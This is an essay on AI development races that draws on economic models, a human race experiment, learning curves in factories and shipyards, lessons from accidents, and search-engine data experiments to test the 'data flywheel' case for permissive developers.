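In a model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm can race without adding danger while it is behind. Two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm and arises once that firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, the firms can settle into a pattern in which the follower races and the leader stops at some point to wait for safety knowledge or for its rival. When the risk is low, both firms race.

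Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases danger. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speeding up and respond. Even when firms can respond to each other, more transparency doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm can quickly detect that the other has stopped, it may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

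### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested such a race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The game builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which unsafe teams move faster but may lose everything they have earned. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and 340 finished.

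Participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

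The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules imply the following expected earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

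| Player's policy | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

Unsafe is the better of these two policies at 10%, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the better policy is the one the rival plays. Playing Safe against an Unsafe rival earns almost nothing, because the rival takes the prize if it survives and nobody wins it otherwise.

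From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. They had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups but found none. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

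The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race.

The evidence that players take more risk when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risk, but mainly for laggards who have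 just been careful. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

### Four simple strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members each follow one of four strategies:

- always Safe;
- always Unsafe;
- start Safe, then copy the rival's last move;
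- start Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

Members tend to imitate those who earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random. If they respond strongly to earnings, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10%, it is to choose Unsafe every time; at 60%, to start with Unsafe and then copy; and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy.

Only winners risk a setback, which helps explain the last result. At 90%, a player who starts Safe against an always-Unsafe rival and then copies that rival loses the race by half a step. The player therefore avoids the setback and earns about 17 units, compared with 7 for choosing Unsafe every time.

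This version of the simulation predicts mostly Unsafe play at 60% and mostly Safe play at 90%, which is not what participants did. The best-fitting version is much noisier: a member comparing itself with another that earned 50 units more has only a 62% chance of copying it. The simulation shows that a few simple rules can produce roughly the observed rates of Unsafe play, but not that participants followed those rules.

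### What the game can show about companies

The experiment suggests that people may take risks because a rival did, even if they don't particularly like risk. The same could be true of executives. The experiment's main advantage is that Fernández Domingos and Han could change the risk while keeping the rest of the race the same, which nobody can do with real AI developers.

But the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. They had one rival, no customers and no regulator, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI company has months to decide, employees who may object, and a reputation to protect. It may also be able to pass much of the harm on to others. Establishing whether developers that trail in the market accept fewer safety constraints requires evidence of their actual conduct.

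Using AI models instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Models that recalled the rules well could still fail to track the state of the race or miscalculate expected earnings. Describing the same game differently could also change their choices.

The game also cannot show that careless development is faster, because its designers assumed this by making an Unsafe move worth 1.5 steps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes a similar assumption because precautions take time and effort. That is plausible for any single precaution, but the dispute is over whether a developer with more precautions makes slower progress overall.

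### If caution costs less speed

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much depends on this assumption. Let complete safety cost h points of score instead of 1, so that the score is a − h·q. When teams know nothing about capabilities, they then choose

q = μ / (h·e·n)

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 60% if h = 1 and 20% if h = 0.5. If h is 0.4 or less, every team chooses complete safety. If h is negative, precautions help a team win.

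Caution may slow a lab less than it seems. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that halves the share of its computing power used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, takes 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the lab's total computing power doubles every six months and additional computing power brings diminishing returns. Both are assumptions rather than measurements, and four months could still decide a close race. In Gan's model, serving customers also uses computing power that could go to research, so wide deployment slows a lab too, unless the revenue pays for more chips.

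**Deployment may reveal harms that regulators could not otherwise discover.** Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that such harms generally favour faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of these harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more cautious, concluding that adoption should start slowly and then speed up when society learns about risks over time.

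Both papers examine what is best for society, not which developer wins. In a race, the source of safety knowledge matters a great deal. If the states in Stafford and colleagues' model learned about safety only by deploying, waiting would not make a state safer, and the permissive state could lead in both safety and capability. This advantage would shrink if lessons about harm spread easily. A cautious developer can study a rival's public failures, and it may learn much of the rest from a limited release to users it monitors closely.

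**Customers may pay for reliability.** *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the agencies money, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the higher fees cover part of the provider's spending on safety. The provider may still spend too little on safety because the agencies keep some of the benefit.

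If reliability also attracts customers, a careful developer may get more feedback than a careless one. The flywheel would then reward precautions, but only those that customers value. A travel agency, for example, gains little from a safeguard that stops strangers from using the same model to build a weapon. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training doesn't make a model less useful, so it cannot show whether safety slows progress.

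**Incidents may stop the permissive team.** In the experiment, a setback destroyed the prize. If the prize had passed to the other player instead, a player facing an always-Unsafe rival at a maximum risk of 60% would have earned about 65 units by always choosing Safe and 39 by always choosing Unsafe. Always choosing Safe would also have been better against an always-Safe rival. At a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe would still have been better. Incidents can therefore favour a cautious developer if they are likely enough and if it can take over the business that its rival loses.

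Temporary stoppages have to be long to have the same effect. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulator that slows down the unsafe firms it catches. A developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as its rival loses its lead only if it is idle for more than a third of the race, or more than one year of a three-year race. By comparison, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days.

In Gan's race, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, so a cautious lab cannot take over after a rival's disaster. The labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from an illustrative scenario. A shared limit on research, set to serve their joint interest, would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. If only one lab adopted that limit, the risk would fall by much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down.

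## How steep learning curves were in factories, and how much rivals learned

How far ahead a permissive developer can get depends largely on two numbers from the earlier illustration, the steepness of the learning curve (b) and the share of a rival's experience that a firm can use (s). Economists have estimated both for factories, which have much longer records than AI developers do.

The oldest estimate, from Wright's 1936 study, is a 20% learning rate for the labour that went into each aircraft. Materials became cheaper more slowly, so the total cost per aircraft fell by a smaller percentage.

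In other industries, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) reported gains from experience ranging from a few per cent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. They also warned that much of what looks like learning is investment. When a firm starts making a new product, it trains its workers, assigns extra engineers and adjusts its equipment, and productivity stays higher afterwards. A constrained AI developer can make such investments without having more users.

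### Memory chips

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) provides the most detailed evidence on how much rivals learned. It uses quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies that made DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output may be faulty, and with practice that can fall below 10%.

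Earlier estimates for chips were crude. The usual figure, a learning rate of 28%, came from comparing average prices with total output, without allowing for other possible causes of lower prices. Andrew Dick found a rate of 7% for one generation of memory chip, and Kenneth Flamm found 36% for another. Harald Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM once he accounted for current output and the passage of time.

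Irwin and Klenow had no data on the companies' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that each company chooses how much to make while taking its rivals' output as given. In that case, a company with a larger market share must have lower costs. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1.8%, as they assumed, a company with 18% of the market has a cost 10% below the price. (This cost is net of what the company will save later by learning from the extra unit.)

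They then looked for the measure of experience that best explained how these costs fell:

experience = own output + α · (output of other firms in the same country) + γ · (output of firms abroad)

Here α and γ are separate values of s for domestic and foreign rivals. The table shows the estimates from Irwin and Klenow's main method. The 16K chip appears twice because the companies also made a later 5-volt version.

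| Chip generation | Learning rate | Learning rate with a time trend | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 16K, 5-volt | 14.0% | 18.5% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% | 0.23 | 0.27 |

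On average, the learning rate was 20%, α was 0.28 and γ was 0.32. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Average spillovers ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 under other plausible assumptions about demand. A more general method gave the same average learning rate but could not measure the spillovers precisely.

The estimates in the middle column assume that costs can also fall steadily with time, however much the companies produced. The average learning rate hardly changes, at 18%, but the rate for the 1M chip falls almost to zero and the rate for the 4M chip rises to 31.5%. For a single product, it can be very hard to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Lafond and colleagues found the same difficulty with experience curves in general.

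### Why the number of rivals matters

Irwin and Klenow concluded that, even with a spillover of 0.3, companies got more of their total experience from the rest of the industry than from their own production. An average of 18 companies made each type of chip, and for any one company, its rivals' combined output was typically more than three times its own. Each company still had a good reason to produce more, because it learned much more from making an extra chip itself than from a rival making one.

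This changes the earlier illustration, which had only two developers. Suppose a leader has three times the experience of each rival, s is 0.3 and the learning rate is 20%. With one rival, the rival's costs are about 19% higher than the leader's. With four rivals, each rival's costs are about 14% higher, and with 17 rivals, about 6%. The gap shrinks because the rivals also learn from one another. A permissive AI developer would therefore have a smaller lead over several rivals that learn from each other than over a single rival.

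Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, so a government that subsidised its own chipmakers was also helping foreign ones learn. They found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster from the same experience, though many Americans in the 1980s feared that Japan's industrial policy had let its companies move down the learning curve faster and drive out American producers.

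Irwin and Klenow could not establish how knowledge passed between companies. It may have moved with engineers who changed jobs, through joint ventures or in informal exchanges. Joint venture partners seemed to learn no more from each other than unconnected companies did, but the estimates were imprecise. The route matters for AI because a developer can keep its logs secret more easily than it can stop its staff from leaving.

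Experience with one generation of chip was of little use for the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial benefit in only two of seven transitions, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven companies that had not made 16K chips entered successfully, and five established ones left. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so a lead in experience didn't last long.

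A later paper, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, also uses quarterly data on DRAM makers, but reports somewhat weaker learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once. Learning was also faster early in a chip's life. If AI products follow the same pattern, the first months after a launch matter most, and a developer that delays could miss its best opportunity to learn unless it can get through that early stage with a small group of testers.

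Spillovers may be larger outside the chip industry. *Learning by Doing and Plant Characteristics*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, found that plants learned more from other firms than from other plants in their own firm. It also found that production experience contributed much more to plants' productivity than formal research and development did. This second result supports the flywheel argument more than anything in the chip data, although the plants' managers were trying to make goods more efficiently rather than invent new ones.

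### Where a factory keeps what it learns

If a factory's knowledge is mostly in its workers' heads, the factory loses it when they leave, and a rival can gain it by hiring them. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examined this using detailed records from one car assembly plant. The plant made nearly 200,000 cars a year in several hundred operations, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Learning by Doing* (2012). Average defect rates halved with each tenfold increase in the number of cars built.

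That works out at a learning rate of about 19%, very close to the figures for aircraft labour and memory chips. Such learning also slows down quickly. At full speed, the plant would build its first 20,000 cars in about five weeks, then need the rest of the year to halve its defects again.

Levitt and his co-authors found that workers were important in discovering problems, but that most of the resulting knowledge went into the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work. When a second shift started some weeks after the first, its defect rate was immediately about as low as the first shift's, even though its workers had not had the same practice.

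Like these workers, an AI developer's users run into failures, and the developer keeps what it learns in its models, tests and training data. This makes the learning easier to retain and harder for rivals to get by hiring, which strengthens the case for the flywheel. But the plant also needed people and procedures to turn each defect into an improvement, and a developer without them would gain little from extra complaints.

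### Experience that fades

Lockheed's L-1011 airliner is the best-known case of a company that seemed to forget what it had learned. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard used labour records for almost every L-1011 built. Labour per aircraft fell at first, as Wright's curve predicted. But when orders fell sharply in the mid-1970s and Lockheed cut production, labour per aircraft rose again. An ordinary learning curve cannot produce such a rise, because it ties labour to accumulated output, which never goes down.

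Benkard explained this with organisational forgetting, in which experience loses value unless new production replaces it. He estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month, which would leave about 61% after a year without new production. When Lockheed introduced a new version of the aircraft, only part of its experience carried over.

A delay matters much less in the long run when experience fades. Suppose two firms produce at the same rate, but one starts six months earlier. Without forgetting, the early firm has 20% more experience after its first three years and 11% more after five. If 4% of experience fades each month, its lead is 9% after three years and only 3% after five. A permanent limit on use does not lose importance this way, because a firm that always produces three times as much as its rival keeps three times the experience. Forgetting also makes an interruption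 more harmful. At the same 4% rate, a firm that has to stop for six months loses about a fifth of its experience, in addition to what it would have learned in that time.

How fast organisations forget is uncertain. Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990 that wartime shipyards lost a quarter of their experience every month, which would leave about 3% after a year. Thompson (2007) used better data from the US National Archives in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found that the shipyards forgot much more slowly.

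The L-1011 itself offers some contrary evidence. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on the costs of the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, around labour strikes. Workers were away and could forget, while managers and supervisors took their places on the production line. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then quickly returned to normal. This suggests that the manufacturers retained knowledge that individual workers might have lost. But strikes are short, whereas a slump in orders can last for years, and managers may also leave during a slump.

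Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues showed in *Learning by doing, organizational forgetting, and industry dynamics* that even moderate forgetting can change how firms compete, not just offset some of their learning. A firm that can lose its experience has to keep selling to retain it, which can lead to very aggressive pricing. A developer in the same position might resist any safety constraint that reduced use of its product, even when it was already well ahead.

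### Shipyards that learned from each other

Between 1941 and 1945, American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. Allan Searle of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated in 1945 that the labour needed per ship fell by 12% to 24% with each doubling of a yard's output. For decades, economists treated the ships as a textbook case of learning by doing.

Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, used new data on wartime shipbuilding to measure how much yards learned from one another. These spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth, and may have contributed more than the yards' own experience. One yard's production helped any other yard only a little, but as in the memory chip industry, many small contributions can add up to more than a firm learns from its own work.

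The yards had less reason to keep secrets than AI developers do. They were building for the same government in wartime, often from the same plans, and one yard's success did not take away another's customers. Other things being equal, competitors would probably learn less from one another than the yards did, but the memory chip companies competed and still learned a good deal.

### Speed, new equipment and cracked hulls

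In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson reopened that question by going back to the original records and examining two things that earlier studies had largely left out.

One was capital. Thompson found that yards kept investing heavily in equipment after they opened, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that their equipment stayed about the same. Since equipment and accumulated output grew together, those researchers had credited experience with gains that came from new equipment. Accounting for the investment reduced the estimated effect of learning by about half.

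The other was quality. To save time and skilled labour, the yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them. A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a steel plate, but in a welded hull it can spread from one plate to the next. Many welded ships developed serious fractures, and a few broke in two. Ten people died when the *John P. Gaines*, a Liberty ship, broke in two off Alaska in November 1943.

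Thompson used later fractures to measure each ship's quality. Fractures were more common in ships that the yards had built quickly, so some of the apparent gain in productivity was a loss of quality. On a learning curve based only on hours of labour, a careless weld done in half the time appears as progress. Similarly, a developer that skips safety tests may appear to learn faster than its rivals if observers look only at how often it releases a new model.

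Haste, the steel and the design all contributed to the cracking. The steel became brittle in cold water, and cracks often started at the square corners of the hatches, which were part of the standard design. Even careful yards were therefore building ships that could crack, and fast work made this shared weakness more dangerous.

This is probably the closest historical parallel to a developer that gains speed by giving up safety. The yards got credit for fast delivery, while the crews faced most of the danger. The government may have been right to accept some risk, since German submarines were sinking cargo ships and a shortage of ships could have led to more deaths than the fractures did.

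But in Thompson's estimates, lower quality accounted for only a small part of the yards' productivity growth, much less than new equipment did. A yard that had kept its standards would have lost only that small part, so the parallel does not show that carelessness explains why some producers move much faster than others.

### What firms learn from accidents

Developers can also learn from accidents. A permissive developer will probably have more of them, and it may learn more from each one than from a routine success.

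*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared the effects of success and failure on organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Launches suit this question because their failures attract attention and are hard to hide (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and on their earlier experience.

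The American space shuttle shows why organizations can learn so little from success. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch of *Atlantis* and struck one of its booster rockets. The strike was a warning, but NASA counted the mission as a success and kept flying. Three months later, foam from the same part of the tank struck the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA then grounded the shuttles for more than two years, and investigators made 29 recommendations.

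This supports the permissive developer's case only in part. If failures teach more than successes, a developer that has more failures may improve faster. But it has to notice them first, and an AI agent's mistakes are often much harder to see than an exploding rocket. A developer can also find failures without causing a disaster. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen himself recommends learning from smaller, less damaging mistakes, which a constrained developer can do in tests and limited releases.

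### Whether accidents teach cautious rivals

Rivals can learn from an accident without having one themselves. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Madsen's earlier study of American coal mines, found that mining organisations became better at preventing disasters after disasters at other organisations' mines as well as their own.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, shows how much rivals can gain from another company's experience. It entered service in 1952, years before its American competitors. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and airlines stopped flying the plane. British investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside it thousands of times, and showed that metal fatigue had torn the cabin open. They published their findings, which American manufacturers could use. When a redesigned Comet began carrying passengers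 in 1958, Boeing's larger 707 followed within weeks. Boeing built more than 800 of them, while de Havilland built just over 100 Comets of all versions.

De Havilland was early rather than reckless, and the 707 also had advantages unrelated to the accidents, including its size and range. Still, de Havilland suffered the accidents and lost four years, while its rivals learned from them without any loss of their own and caught up.

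Whether rivals learn this much from an AI accident depends on what the developer discloses. Under international aviation rules, accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, and states should publish the final reports. Manufacturers therefore learn in detail what caused a rival's crash. If an AI developer investigates an incident privately, its rivals may learn only that something went wrong. That can still help them decide where to look, but the developer keeps the most useful information, which is the cause.

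Rivals also learn more from an accident if their own products are similar. Metal fatigue threatens every pressurised aircraft, so all manufacturers can learn from an accident it causes. An AI developer may learn nothing from a fault in a rival's filters if its own are different, but a new way of tricking language models may work on all of them.

Permissiveness looks less attractive if the causes of accidents become public while ordinary feedback stays private. Most of the harm from an accident falls on the permissive developer or on outsiders, but every developer can learn from it. The permissive developer keeps to itself mainly what it learns from routine use, the kind of experience that Madsen and Desai found less instructive. Rules that require developers to publish the causes of serious incidents could therefore reduce the advantage of having few safety constraints, as well as make AI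 safer.

### From factories to AI models

A factory learning curve mostly measures how much cheaper the same product becomes, and does not measure how quickly a firm learns to make a better one. The closest AI equivalent is the cost of answering a question with an existing model, which a developer with more users may well learn to reduce. The data flywheel claim is mainly about capability, so learning rates for aircraft labour or faulty chips cannot settle it.

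Irwin and Klenow's results on successive generations of chips are a closer comparison to AI, because they show whether making one product helped a company make the next, and usually it did not help much. AI developers may do better, since they can keep old conversations and use them to train a new model, whereas much of what a chip factory learned concerned equipment and patterns for one particular chip. But feedback also goes out of date, since even a million corrections are of little value if the new model no longer makes those errors.

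Software is also much easier to copy than a factory's way of working. Engineers at IBM reported that the company's chip plants in Germany and Vermont quickly adopted each other's improvements, but that this took regular reviews and "hard work on both sides of the ocean". Yui Kimura, who studied the Japanese industry, thought such lessons transferred only partly between plants because each had its own conditions. An AI developer can put an improved model on all its servers almost at once, so every user benefits from what the developer learned from a few.

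For AI, s could be higher or lower than the 0.3 found for memory chips, depending on whether rivals can copy the model itself. A rival that obtained the model would get nearly all of the learning immediately, at no risk and with no users of its own. If the developer keeps the model secure, rivals may learn less than chipmakers did, because departing engineers can't memorize billions of numerical settings. Rivals can still learn from the model's answers, and studies of copying between AI developers give a better idea of how much than the chip data does.

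Finally, the unit of experience is different. Each aircraft Lockheed built took a large amount of work, and the workers could learn from all of it. An AI developer may receive far more conversations than it can examine or use for training. If its annotators can review 100,000 conversations a month, they can still review only 100,000 when its users increase from ten million to thirty million, though the developer can choose them more carefully.

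## Experiments on whether more user data makes search engines better

Search engines log what people click, so a researcher can hide part of a log, leave the ranking software unchanged and measure how much worse the results become. This is a cleaner test than factory records allow, because those records rarely show whether experience, investment or the passage of time made production cheaper.

### How clicks improve a ranking

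Suppose someone searches for a repair manual, skips the first three results and opens the fourth. The search engine adds one to its count of clicks on that page for that query. If many people do the same, the engine can move the page up. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* that these counts help predict what the next person wants, and that engineers can also use them to retrain the ranking algorithm. Engines also pool clicks from similar queries, so people who word a question differently still improve one another's results.

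A search engine can start without user data. Yahoo, the leader in the 1990s, sorted websites by hand, and Google at first ranked pages by the links between them. Klein and colleagues date Google's use of click logs to 2001 and its market lead to 2003, so Google entered with a new method and gained an advantage in data only later.

Every engine has plenty of clicks for popular queries, but many searches are for something that few people have looked up before. Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that promised its users privacy. Cliqz sorted a week of German users' queries from April 2020 by popularity:

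| Queries | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least popular 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The bottom two rows account for 74% of searches, and Cliqz received each of those queries only about once a week.

As a search engine grows, rare queries make up a smaller share of its traffic, and more of its searches are for queries it has received before. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing over 12 months were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times. Once a week is about 50 times a year, so Bing's figure is roughly comparable to the earlier once-a-week figure, and it is about half as large.

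The US government and several states stressed rare queries when they sued Google for monopolising search. Their proposed findings, *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, cite an analysis by their expert witness, Professor Whinston, showing that Bing had never received 99.8% of the phrases that Google had received between one and four times. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because a phrase that is very rare on one engine will usually be missing from another, and Google had probably never received many of Bing's rarest phrases either.

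### Taking data away from Cliqz

Klein and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from each row of the table. Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 with 12 amounts of click data, from 100% of what it had down to 0.1%, while keeping its algorithm and its index of web pages the same. Two research assistants and 563 online workers rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, and did not know which engine had produced which results.

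For queries in the top three rows, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. With all its data, Cliqz did about as well as Google on these queries. For rare queries, the ratings were much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. A second measure, how many of Cliqz's top five results also appeared in Google's, showed the same pattern.

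Klein and colleagues consider these estimates conservative, because a company with less data would also have trained a worse algorithm. However, their method of removing data probably exaggerates the loss for rare queries. They multiplied each click count by the fraction of data to be kept and rounded down, so a page with a single past click lost it even when 90% of the data was kept. If they had instead removed a random tenth of Cliqz's log, about nine in ten of those pages would have kept their click.

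The experiment also only removed data. It shows that Cliqz needed the data it had, and suggests that more would have helped with rare queries, but it cannot show how much Google's data would have narrowed the gap between them. Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient. The evidence that sharing is necessary is weaker than the evidence that data improve results.

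Cliqz was already learning from its rivals' users through its browser and a Firefox extension, which sent it anonymised records of people's searches on any engine, including which results they chose. Because Cliqz could learn from Google searches it hadn't served, s in the learning-curve illustration was well above zero. This was not enough to keep the company open, and it announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

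Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei and colleagues at another small search engine, in China, that used the market leader's data to help generate search suggestions. When the researchers cut off this access for some users, clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%. In this experiment the engine could adjust its algorithm to the loss, as a company would in practice, so the 4.6% is the drop that remained after any adjustment.

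### What Bing would gain from Google's data

Bing is much larger than Cliqz, so more data may improve it less. To estimate the effect of more data on Bing, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search terms for which Bing had no record in the previous year and followed them for a year as searches accumulated. They measured quality by the click-through rate, defined here as the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

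Simply comparing early searches with later ones would mislead. People may click less on a news story once they know about it, even if the results have improved. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in click-through that came from a change in the top result. They fitted this curve:

r(n) = α + β · (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of past searches for a query, r(n) is the click-through rate, α is the starting rate, β sets the value of additional data, and θ sets how quickly that value declines. When θ is 0, each search raises the rate by the same amount. As θ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, so each doubling of past searches raises the rate by the same amount. The estimates were 0.0056 for β and 0.946 for θ, so the curve is close to logarithmic.

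With these numbers, going from one search to ten adds about 1.4 percentage points to the click-through rate. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2 points, but takes 9,000 more searches. More data keeps helping, but each additional search adds much less.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google's share of American desktop search, the market they studied, is about eight times Bing's. If click-through rate is a fair measure of quality, these figures imply a learning exponent, b, of roughly 0.03, compared with 0.32 for Wright's aircraft.

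Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. They had to assume that more data affects clicks only by changing the results, and that a curve for new queries also applies to popular ones. Their main estimate leaves out what a search engine learns from one query about another, although including it gave similar results. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

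### How weak the loop is in search

A flywheel also works only if better results attract more users. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 people, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. When the researchers asked Google users to choose an engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 for using Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing afterwards. Most said it was better than they had expected.

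A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people who received the offer. They noticed and rated the results less relevant. Yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated both halves of the loop together. When something else changed market shares, the feedback from data made the change only about 1% larger. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9%. Removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

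The earlier condition for a lead to grow without spillover, b·m > 1, leads to the same conclusion. With b at 0.03, m must exceed 33, so an engine that is 1% better must attract about 40% more use. The experiment provides no evidence that searchers respond so strongly.

This experiment is the most direct measurement of a data flywheel in a large market, and it found only a very weak feedback loop. However, it was short and took place after Google had led for about 20 years. Additional data helps a newcomer with hardly any clicks more than it helps Bing, and the loop may have been stronger when Google was small.

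### Why other studies seem to disagree

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, came to a more sceptical conclusion about data. They studied what happened when search engines changed how long they kept their logs in response to pressure from policymakers. Yahoo, for example, cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 and later extended it to 18, according to Slashdot's *Google, Bing, Yahoo Data Retention Doesn't Improve Search Quality, Study Claims*. The changes had no clear effect on how much traffic the engines sent to other websites. Chiou and Tucker inferred that old data give an engine less of an advantage than people often suppose. (Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.)

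Their result is compatible with an effect as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found. Cutting the data from 13 months to 3 halves it about twice. On Bing's curve, each halving lowers click-through by roughly half a percentage point, so the expected loss is about one point, or less if old clicks are less useful than recent ones. Such a loss could easily go undetected in total traffic to other websites, which is a coarse measure and comes largely from popular queries.

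Yahoo may not have lost all the information either. *Yahoo! Data Retention*, a post by the American digital rights group CDT, describes Yahoo's 90-day limit as applying to logs in identifiable form. A search engine can remove whatever identifies a user and still keep a count of how many people clicked each page.

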